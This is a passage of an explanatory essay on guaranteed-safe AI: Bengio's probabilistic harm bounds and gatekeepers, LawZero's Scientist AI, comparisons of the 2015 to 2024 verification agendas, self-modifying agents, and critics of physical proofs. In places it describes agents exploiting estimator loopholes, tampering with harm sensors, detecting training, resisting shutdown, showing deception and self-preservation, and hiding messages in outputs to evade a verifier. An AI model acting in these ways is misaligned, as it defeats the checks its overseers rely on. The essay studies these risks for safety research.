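The proposition assumes that the true theory $\tau^*$ is on a finite or countable list and has a prior above zero, that no two theories on the list make the same predictions, and that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. Under these conditions, $\tau^*$ eventually becomes the most probable theory. The theory $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product of probability and predicted harm. Since $\tilde\tau$ is then no more probable than $\tau^*$, it must predict at least as much harm. The proposition does not specify how much data is needed.

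### When an agent changes its own data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are not independent and the true theory may never become the most probable one. However, for any small $\delta$, there is at least a $1-\delta$ chance that the true theory's probability never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues explain this by comparing one divided by the true theory's probability to a share price that does not rise on average. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold, investors could profit on average by buying the share and waiting for that moment to sell.

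One result is a weak bound:

$$h(\tau^*) \leq \frac{\max_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,h(\tau)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

If $\delta = 0.01$ and the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand, a largest product of 0.009 gives a limit of 900, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

For a stronger bound, the gatekeeper ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those above it. The estimate is the highest risk under any theory it keeps. In the bridge example, $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps the dry and wet theories and gives an estimate of 5%, while $\alpha = 0.005$ also keeps the ice theory and gives 90%. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory $\tau^*$ always stays in the set and the estimate is never too low.

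This bound covers every possible action at every moment, so an agent cannot defeat it by choosing its actions cleverly. In theory, that solves the problem of the planner and its million routes. But the bound requires extreme caution when the true theory has a small prior. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a theory 1,000 bits long, about two lines of text, starts at roughly $10^{-301}$. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller still, almost any theory can block an action until the evidence against that theory is overwhelming.

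The solution also requires exact probabilities, which nobody can compute for a realistic list of theories. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate them, but they say it is an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator. The theorem doesn't cover the estimator's mistakes, so the planner's problem returns.

Another loophole arises when the data come from a device that records harm. While the device works, the theories "harm occurred" and "the device recorded harm" make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both theories. If the first theory also counts tampering with the device as harm, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt to tamper with it.

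### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tried their rules in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten bits determines which features add to its average payout. The agent starts by treating all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists as equally likely. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the levers that attract the agent are also the dangerous ones. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games.

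For comparison, one gatekeeper had the true list. It prevented nearly all explosions under strict limits but often failed when the limit allowed a 10% risk per turn. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or 93%. A small risk per step accumulates, as it does in the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues.

With $\alpha$ close to 0, the gatekeeper based on the stronger bound blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a gatekeeper that used the plain weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The true list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. The intermediate values that still allowed a reasonable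 reward were therefore probably outside the guarantee. The game illustrates the trade-off between safety and reward well, but it gives little reason to prefer the stronger bound to the weighted average.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. On 3 June that year, Bengio launched the Montreal non-profit LawZero, which started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2025) cited evidence of deception and self-preservation in leading AI models as a reason for its founding. It describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and aims to build a system with high intelligence but limited goals and means to act. One part of the system generates ideas, and a neutral estimator judges them.

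The most detailed account so far is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The Predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language, given a fixed collection of data. Two features are meant to keep it from acquiring goals:

- The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The Predictor learns to explain why people write what they write, including their lies and threats, instead of imitating them.
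- Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. It may predict that an announcement will cause a bank run, but nobody selects a version of it because its announcements led to fewer bank runs.

A gatekeeper then uses the Predictor to compare the risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. Small increases in risk can still accumulate over many answers. If each of ten answers doubles the odds of a disaster, the odds rise by a factor of 1,024, from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The 2026 paper therefore assumes separately that a gatekeeper with ideal probabilities would keep the total risk over all its answers within an acceptable limit.

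### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

The paper's main theorem concerns a different probability from the 2024 bounds. It limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind its gatekeeper:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Researchers would group randomly initialised networks, before training, by how well they do on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group with similar scores, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

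The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, for a mental-health chatbot to harm 100 users, the Predictor must wrongly approve 100 messages to each. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

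However, errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor with the single false belief that flattery never harms anyone might approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of networks had this belief, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 1%, no matter how many messages there were. The paper acknowledges that its argument from rarity can fail if dangerous errors lie in directions that many networks share.

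Researchers could disprove a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding too many dangerous networks, but sampling alone cannot confirm that the value is tiny. Untrained networks almost never score as well as trained ones, so random sampling would rarely reach the groups that matter most. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is no easier to measure. The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small is that there is no direct reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors. This is plausible but does not provide a numerical estimate.

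LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, described it as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion matters because LawZero is already working on such agents.

### What exists in 2026

The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. It specifies what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves tests of its assumptions about language to future work. The full design requires training a Predictor from scratch, which would be expensive, instead of adapting an existing language model. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. In November, Be Giant still described the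 system as under construction.

LawZero has published experiments on other people's models. In one, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify which sentence the researchers had disturbed inside the network, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance resembled dropout, a training technique. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is being trained, which would make its behaviour in training a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use.

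### Is the true theory on the list?

The 2024 bounds all require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If the list of theories omits the true one, the theories that best predict the observations still gain probability, but they may be badly wrong about harm. Suppose the car's list contains only dry and wet roads, and the bridge is icy. Each time a wheel slips, the car assigns more probability to the wet theory, which puts the risk at 5% when it is really 90%. A Knightian set that omitted ice would have the same gap.

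The 2026 paper also requires that one of the models considered be correct. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because their theories can be computer programs of any length, which should be able to express every known scientific model. This makes it plausible that an infinite list of theories contains a correct one, but a real system will examine only a tiny part of that list, and the correct theory may be so long that its prior probability is negligible. The 2024 paper suggests bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, but leaves finding such bounds as an open problem.

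The newer theorem also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian probabilities given the data, not by what actually happens. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor can let the hazard through and still count as safe. The paper explicitly leaves open whether the data are good enough.

The slot-machine game did not test this assumption, because the true list was always among the 1,024 candidates. Researchers could remove the true list and count how often the cautious estimate is too low. They could then also remove the closest remaining candidates, to measure how close to the truth a candidate must be for the estimate to hold.

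## What the later proposals kept from 2015 and what they changed

The verification theorems of the 2015 agenda have the form "if the assumption φ holds, the system meets the requirement ψ". Like Bengio's bounds, they guarantee nothing if φ is false. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 kept this form but changed much of what surrounds it.

| | 2015: Russell and colleagues | 2023: Tegmark and Omohundro | 2024: Dalrymple and colleagues |
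|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | An assumption φ | Formal models of hardware and attackers | A world model that includes uncertainty |
| Requirement | ψ, which nobody can prove to be the right one | A specification that people write with help from AI | A specification that states how much risk is acceptable |
| Result | "High confidence" | Proof | Proof, a limit on a probability, or an estimate |
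| Object of the check | The agent's design, including how it learns | A program before it runs, or an action before it takes effect | The AI system or its output |
| Proof writer | People, in both examples of success | AI | Increasingly AI |
| Place of verification | One of four headings | The only path to guaranteed control | A duty of developers above some level of risk |
| Self-modification | An open problem | Rules for changing the rules | Not discussed |

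### From an assumption to a world model

A 2015 theorem needs only one more number to become a 2024 guarantee. Suppose engineers have proved that a car meets ψ whenever φ holds, and that φ fails with probability at most $q$ under every distribution in the world model. Then, under each distribution $P$,

$$P(\psi) \geq P(\varphi) \geq 1 - q$$

For the car on a road of uncertain grip, φ is the assumption that the road is not too slippery, and $q$ is 1 in 10,000. This gives the same guarantee as the world model did. With $q$, people can compare the danger with a limit, which they cannot do with an assumption alone. But somebody has to find $q$, and for a rare hazard that may be harder than the proof.

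Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not distinguish their work from the 2015 agenda, which also stated its assumptions about the world, φ, explicitly.

The requirement ψ became the safety specification, which brought the problem of validity into the framework. Russell and colleagues had summed up verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?" Under the 2024 definition, the specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, and regulators and other outsiders can challenge it. For example, someone reading the braking car's specification could notice that it covers only obstacles ahead, and ask about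 lorries behind before one hits the car, whereas nobody could find that gap by inspecting a network trained on recorded driving.

AI could also help reviewers by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. For the robot vacuum cleaner, one specification might reward dirt collected and another a clean floor. A robot that keeps dumping its dirt and collecting it again scores well only on the first, so anyone who sees this case can choose between them. If both specifications omit the cat, comparing them will not reveal the omission. The later proposals make a specification easier to audit, but they still cannot prove that it is the right one.

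### Where the ambition grew

Under the 2015 agenda, engineers could avoid modelling the road by proving only that a system acts correctly on the knowledge it has. For example, they can prove from the code that a car brakes whenever its vision component reports an obstacle, because this rule relates an input to an output. To prove that the car will not hit anyone, they need a world model, because the specification concerns the outcome. Under the 2024 definition, this model should cover every potential future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

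What counts as "relevant" depends on the specification. If it forbids only collisions with obstacles ahead, engineers can leave the lorry out of the model, but if it forbids causing injuries, they have to include the lorry and its driver's reaction time. A developer can therefore satisfy the definition easily by writing a narrow specification.

Russell and colleagues already wanted to reason about physical outcomes in 2015. They called for a theory that links specifications to physical states and listed it as a long-term research topic. By 2024, a model of those outcomes was part of the definition of a guaranteed safe AI system.

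The later proposals also give verification more importance relative to other kinds of safety work. The 2015 agenda says that "when possible, it is desirable" for systems such as self-driving cars to be verifiable. Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to guaranteed control. Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability to bear the burden of showing that those systems are safe, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices already do.

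In the abstract of the 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach is necessary, but in the discussion they recommend a portfolio that includes cheaper tests. They also describe another possible way to get a guarantee, which is to extract a readable policy from a network and prove its safety directly, without a separate world model. Michaud and colleagues took an early step towards this by extracting programs from small networks. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that a world model will often be simpler than a good policy, much as the axioms of Euclidean geometry are easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them, but they leave the choice between the two methods to experiment.

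The later proposals partly merged the 2015 headings of security and control with verification. Russell and colleagues worried that an agent might resist being switched off because that would stop it from completing its task, and they called for research on agents without this tendency. Tegmark and Omohundro would put the off switch in the hardware, so that a chip stops when its tokens run out, whatever the agent's goals. The 2015 agenda also suggested "containers" for AI systems in case validity and control remained unsolved. In guaranteed safe AI, a verifier that checks every output does a similar job, but as a central part of the design rather than a fallback.

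### Where it shrank or shifted

The 2015 agenda called for high confidence, the 2023 paper for proof, and the 2024 paper for a limit on risk. In this respect, the 2024 paper is closer to the agenda than to the 2023 paper. It mentions societal risk curves, which set the yearly frequency people will tolerate for accidents of each size. Safety rules can then be strictest for the worst accidents without requiring zero risk.

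An argument for this change appeared before the agenda did. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent must assume some prior probabilities before it can prove anything about its environment, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. That is right about the agent's conclusion as a whole, since a proof cannot correct a bad prior, but a proof can still remove mistakes in the reasoning from the prior to that conclusion.

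In 2015, researchers hoped to gain confidence that an agent would learn to meet its design criteria. The 2024 definition instead lets developers verify only the output, even if nobody can interpret the network that produced it. Developers then need a world model good enough to judge each output, but no theorem about what the network has learned.

The later proposals also relied on AI to write the proofs, whereas the 2015 agenda mentions theorem provers only as an example of powerful systems whose behaviour researchers might need to control. To avoid creating a new danger, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only on a proof assistant. One model translates informal statements into formal ones, and another tries to prove them. If a proof succeeds and the formal statement helps to prove others, as the informal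 original did, the system treats the translation as correct and trains on it. This test could still accept a true and useful statement that differs slightly from the original, and such a difference would matter a great deal in a safety specification.

Automation may also ease the old worry that proofs would take too many resources for a team racing against competitors. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that much of the work will need to be done only once. Once good specifications and tools exist, verifying the next system could take little work, whereas developers have to repeat thorough tests for each new model. The saving will be smaller if the next system can do things that the old world model does not cover.

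### The self-improving agent

The later proposals do not address the agenda's question about self-improving agents, which cannot prove in a formal system $T$ that a successor using $T$ is reliable. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Gödel's incompleteness theorem only to distinguish it from the completeness theorem they use, and they leave rule changes to meta-contracts. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss neither Gödel nor self-modification.

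Even so, checking outputs avoids part of the problem. The agenda cites *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), which describes a machine that builds an assistant to find proofs. The machine cannot conclude that an action is safe just because the assistant reports having proved it, but if the assistant hands over the proof, the machine can check it line by line and then act. A proof checker always works from the full proof, so it never needs a theorem that $T$ is reliable. Its designers decided to trust $T$ and built that trust into the checker.

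The software that proposes actions can therefore change often without requiring a new proof. The braking car's driving software could rewrite itself every night and the existing proof would still hold, as long as the software could not alter or bypass the braking rule.

This solution has limits. Weaver notes that a short argument may show that a proof exists even when the proof itself is astronomically long. A gatekeeper that requires the full proof would have to block the action.

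A more serious difficulty is that an agent may be able to prove each case of a claim but not the claim itself. As an example, Weaver numbers all possible proofs and lets claim $n$ be the statement that proof number $n$ is not a valid proof of 0 = 1 in $T$.

1. If claim $n$ is true, a finite check confirms it, so $T$ can prove it.
2. If claim $n$ is false, $T$ is inconsistent and can prove anything, including claim $n$.
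3. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that it can prove every one of the claims.
4. The single statement that all the claims are true means that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent $T$ cannot prove that.

In the same way, an agent might know that it can prove each day's action safe without being able to prove that all its future actions will be safe. A gatekeeper that checks one action at a time doesn't need the general proof. But if the proposed action is to start a successor that will run without a gatekeeper, the verifier must consider everything the successor might do, which again requires a general proof that may be unavailable. The 2024 paper offers some practical help by suggesting that a system be approved only for a limited period, after which it must pass a new check or shut down.

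The gatekeeper's own rule may also need to change. For example, the driving software might propose a new figure for the guaranteed braking in the rule that required a gap of 17.35 m before the car could accelerate. If it lowers the figure from 5 to 4 m/s², the required gap rises to about 20.4 m. The new rule then permits only actions that the old one already permitted, so a machine can prove that the change causes no new collisions. Raising the figure to 6 m/s² reduces the gap to about 15.3 m, which no proof from the old assumptions can justify, so somebody has to measure the brakes.

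*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a working example of controlled self-modification. The system has several levels of interpreters (programs that run other programs), and a program can change the rules of the level that runs it. Each change must come with a Lean proof that existing behaviour stays the same. One accepted change lets programs use a number as a function, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24, while 1 + 2 is still 3. The system rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because no such proof exists. A program can also change the policy for accepting changes, but only if the level above approves.

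Amin expects language models to propose changes together with their proofs, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want from meta-contracts. In both designs, people still have to trust the top level, because no higher level checks it. Amin's example preserves the behaviour of a small programming language, which is much easier to define than the safety of an AI agent.

Logicians have meanwhile looked for ways to design agents that can trust themselves. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, tried an axiom that lets an agent trust future versions of itself that use the same proof system. The axiom was so powerful that it could justify terrible decisions. Weaver proposed a weaker notion, "assertible". His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but not that everything assertible is true. An agent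 would be allowed to act on assertible claims. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements.

Another way around the obstacle is to give up proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies estimates that an agent revises as it considers new arguments. It suggests that such an estimator could plausibly trust itself, because the theorem that prevents a proof system from doing so does not seem to apply. A self-trusting estimator would suit the 2024 framework, which already accepts probabilities, but whether one is possible is still a conjecture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the early work on the obstacle, acknowledged in *New report* (2015) that real agents were unlikely to act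 entirely on formal proofs. It studied formal proofs because they were the best available model of how an agent could reason about a successor too intelligent to predict.

### Whether it was a return

The theorems sought in the proposals of 2023 and 2024 have the same form as those sought in 2015. Tegmark co-wrote all three documents, and Russell co-wrote two of them.

Work on verification never stopped after 2015, so the later proposals were not a return to an abandoned goal. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues defined "Verified AI" as the goal of designing AI systems with "strong, ideally provable" assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. Seshia later co-authored the 2024 paper, which lists the revised version of that work among its central examples.

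The later authors also describe the origins of their approach differently. Dalrymple and colleagues name seven central examples of it, all from 2020 or later. They trace the separation of world model, specification and verifier to the General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Dalrymple also thanks Drexler, whose open agency model replaces a single opaque agent with separate parts for specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution. In a March 2024 note on his earlier draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple wrote that he still considered his British programme an open agency architecture.

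The 2024 paper cites the 2016 article by Seshia and colleagues but not the 2015 agenda. Tegmark and Omohundro do not cite the agenda either. They trace their approach to a 2018 talk by Tegmark and to a 2013 paper and a 2023 talk by Omohundro. The agenda may still have influenced the later papers, since some of the same people worked on them, but they did not present the new work as its continuation.

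Tegmark and Russell can fairly be said to have returned to an earlier goal of their own. "Convergence", the term Dalrymple and colleagues use, better describes the wider group, whose researchers came from several traditions and arrived at a similar kind of guarantee. Most of them left the problem of the self-improving agent to others.

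## The objection that physical outcomes cannot be proved

Critics soon criticized the world model, the part of the 2024 framework that connects a proof to physical events. In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in an essay that formal verification would not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library and had declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, made a similar argument in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann, a co-author of that paper, answered both critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

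Both critics support formal verification. Dickson expects it to keep making spacecraft and cars safer, and Hatfield-Dodds wants it used alongside other methods. They object to the claim that it can prove what happens once a system acts outside the computer.

### A verified lander can still crash

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of flaws in its code. Their proof did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. According to Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

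Dickson concludes that engineers can at best prove things about rough approximations of a system's behaviour, over short periods. He also argues that if such proofs were practical, someone would probably already have proved that a drone can never crash, because that proof would be extremely valuable. Omohundro replies that people have attempted proofs only when the stakes were high, because they took so much skilled labour, and that AI will soon greatly reduce that labour. This explains why verified software is rare, but it is less convincing for drones, because engineers also lack a complete model of gusts, ageing batteries and birds.

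Ammann agrees that a guarantee is about a model, but points out that a model can be true without being exact, like the assumption that a car brakes at 5 m/s² or more. She calls a model a sound overapproximation if it covers everything that can really happen, and perhaps more.

One critic, quoted in a comment on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. A model that allows anything to happen is sound, but nobody can prove anything with it. Omohundro gives a small example in the discussion below *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a list of research projects by Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024). Suppose a program must find the range of $x - x$, given only that $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the simplest method treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated, so it returns a range from $0 - 1 = -1$ to $1 - 0 = 1$, which is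 sound but far too wide.

Better methods track that both copies are the same number, but this takes a lot of computation when many quantities depend on each other. Another commenter argued that for a large language model the ranges would become too wide to be useful. Omohundro accepted that bounding such networks might not be fruitful, and returned to the 2023 plan of having AI write simpler programs with proofs.

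Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, which engineers approximated with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat many human players, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody had a certified limit on the error in this approximation. The example therefore shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that engineers can prove a model sound. The consequences of an error are also minor in table tennis.

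She has a better answer to the complaint about short periods. In one design with a backup controller, the verifier checks only that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. The rule that lets a car accelerate only if it can still stop works the same way. Each check covers a fraction of a second, but repeated checks can protect the car for a whole journey, provided the assumptions behind the backup hold.

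### Physical laws and starting conditions

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules from which a computer could derive what will happen. Omohundro disagrees about physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll says the two theories apply up to energies of about $10^{11}$ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts.

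Even if Carroll is right, nobody can calculate the grip of a tyre from the laws of particle physics. Scientists use a chain of approximations, from particles to atoms to materials, and rely on experiments to choose and check them. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay doubted that anyone could predict in detail how water freezes under pressure without observing it first. For a level 4 world model, engineers would need to prove that no approximation in the chain leaves out anything important. Omohundro is probably right that the basic laws are known well enough for everyday machines, but Dickson is right that engineers can't yet derive most of what they need from those laws.

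Predicting a physical outcome also requires knowing the system's initial state. Dickson describes a project at Google that mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about one-millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and people would have to correct the errors in the map. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. They would infer this state from data and allow for the remaining uncertainty.

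Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete measurements. A lower limit was enough for the braking proof, but only because engineers know which few quantities matter for braking and how to measure them. Researchers have no such short list for a brain or an immune system.

People's reactions are especially hard to bound. Ammann wants guaranteed safe AI to cover systems that could exploit human psychology, and a commenter on her reply asked how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of that. Her essay offers a solution to one part of the problem, secret messages hidden in an AI system's output. If 1,024 different programs would all solve a task, the system could send 10 bits of information by choosing among them, or about a page of text over 1,000 such tasks. If the verifier also requires a proof that the solution is the only correct one, the system can only give that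 solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This works for tasks with a single right answer, but most advice and conversation doesn't have one.

### Does every safety method have this problem?

Hatfield-Dodds says that the framework leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers listed the dangers that worry them and examined each one directly. Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models against such criticism by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way.

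The first part of this reply is correct, but it shows only that the alternatives to proof also need assumptions, not that anyone can find a world model good enough for a proof.

The second part is too strong. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it reduces pain until 1971. For seventy years, doctors had no model from which they could have proved much about the drug, but they had plenty of evidence about its effects. That evidence also relied on an assumption, that future patients would resemble earlier ones, but doctors could make it without the understanding of the chemistry that a proof would have required. Observation could not *ensure* safety for every patient, but if "ensure" means certainty, the argument no longer counts against people who are satisfied with good evidence.

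Tests are weak against an intelligent adversary. That is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't make the proof easier to get.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, so accurate world models must be possible by the time such systems exist. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a defender's proof has to cover every plan an attacker might try. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that defenders may be able to use the same advances in modelling as attackers.

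Ammann's reply is more modest. She says it is not clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more doubtful ones, and that its assumptions are at least written down. Engineers can then monitor them while the system runs. The critic who called useful overapproximations "risible" thought monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who had a guarantee. But monitoring is still useful if the guarantee is conditional, because it checks whether the condition still holds. The critic does have a point about the word "guaranteed", which many readers will take to mean more than "guaranteed if the model is right".

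Dickson interprets the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero. This is unfair to the 2024 paper, which also accepts limits on probabilities, but it is close to what Tegmark said in December 2023 about making harm physically impossible.

### Two theorems about a DNA synthesiser

The disagreement is sharpest over machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving their products safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson thinks it would require simulating an entire human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations modeled 20 minutes of a minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Defenders of the proposals replied that no one had called for such a simulation.

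The two sides have different theorems in mind, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention both. They list synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier early projects. In a later example, a synthesiser must reject any sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and accept beneficial sequences.

An order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and the machine holds a fixed list of forbidden strings. The easier theorem is that its program accepts only orders that contain none of them. The program checks each position in turn and rejects the order if a forbidden string begins there. The invariant is that no forbidden string begins at any position checked so far. It holds at the start, when the program has checked nothing, and each step either preserves it or rejects the order. If the program reaches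 the end, the order therefore contains no forbidden string. This short proof covers every possible order, which testing could not do, since there are about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ orders of just 100 letters.

Biologists write the list, and engineers can then construct the proof without any biology. They need the list, the program, and the assumptions that the machine makes exactly what the program approved and that nobody can bypass the program.

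To prove the harder theorem, that nothing the machine makes is harmful, researchers would have to predict how every possible product would affect different human bodies. They would also need to know how customers would use it, because the same material may help one laboratory develop a treatment and another do damage. Hatfield-Dodds challenged supporters to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's legitimate research.

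Ammann proposes an intermediate approach. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would check that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This requires a model of only a tiny patch of the cell's surface, because a virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect people, whatever happens in the rest of the body.

| What engineers would prove | What they need to know | What remains |
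|---|---|---|
| The machine rejects every sequence on a list | The list, the program and the hardware | Dangers missing from the list |
| The machine rejects every virus that might enter a human cell | A model that never overlooks a way in | Other kinds of harm, and useful products that it rejects |
| Nothing the machine makes is harmful | The effects of every product in every use | A model that nobody knows how to build |

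Ammann's idea is a good answer to Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would be enough. She admits that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies and that it is too hard for current methods. For the method to be sound, researchers would have to prove that their model never misses a real interaction. It would also not cover toxins, which can hurt people without infecting anyone.

The same distinction between proving that a system is safe from attack and proving that it is no danger to others exists in software, where every bit is knowable in principle. A programmer can use a description of a program to prove that it never writes outside its own memory. But as one commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out, proving that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require knowing about that database and every other system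 the program might reach.

### From the design to the device

Even a correct proof may not describe the synthesiser a buyer receives, because that machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Dickson expects that physical guarantees would require continuous, intrusive inspections, and that the user of an online chatbot could not check anything. Ammann suggests using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie each certificate to a particular device. This could show that a chip holds a particular secret key, but not that the factory built the rest of the chip as designed, so buyers would still have to trust or inspect the factory.

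Honest manufacturers also make chips that break the assumptions of software proofs. Such proofs usually assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program writes a new one. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to access. The problem gets worse as manufacturers pack memory cells closer together.

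For example, suppose the braking car stores its guaranteed braking of 5 m/s² as the binary number 101. If an attacker flips the middle bit, the number becomes 111, or 7. At 10 m/s, the program now calculates that a gap of about 12.1 m is enough, while the car still needs 15 m. The proof remains correct, but it applies only to a program that uses the number 5.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Their remedy, taken from Tegmark and Omohundro, is to build systems from simple devices that each have their own physical proof. Omohundro writes in the discussion of his projects with Goldhaber that chip companies have used formal methods mainly to check digital logic. He thinks a full solution to Rowhammer will probably need a model of the electromagnetism and materials in the memory chip.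 He also mentions Sinkclose, a flaw disclosed in August 2024 that affects AMD processors going back to 2006.

He recognises that a deeper model may not be enough. Mechanical engineers have good formulas for the strength of steel beams, but an adversary could tamper with the steelworks so that the beams no longer fit the formulas. The model must therefore include the ways its own assumptions could fail. Each extension covers more attacks but also adds assumptions, for instance about who has access to the steelworks.

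One of Goldhaber and Omohundro's projects would test the argument on a provably unpickable mechanical lock, which is much simpler than a computer. Omohundro would separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, because ordinary locks do both in the same place, which lockpickers exploit. Hatfield-Dodds called the project a "beautifully compact crux" and bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that it would fail. Goldhaber loses if by the end of 2026 there is no verified design, or fewer than three working copies. He wins if such locks then survive serious attempts by experts until the end of 2027.

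At these odds, the bet was worth taking for anyone who gave the lock more than a 9% chance. Goldhaber later put the chance below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. A missed deadline would be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, since hardly anybody seems to have tried to make one. It would be stronger evidence against the hope that better AI would soon lead to physical proofs.

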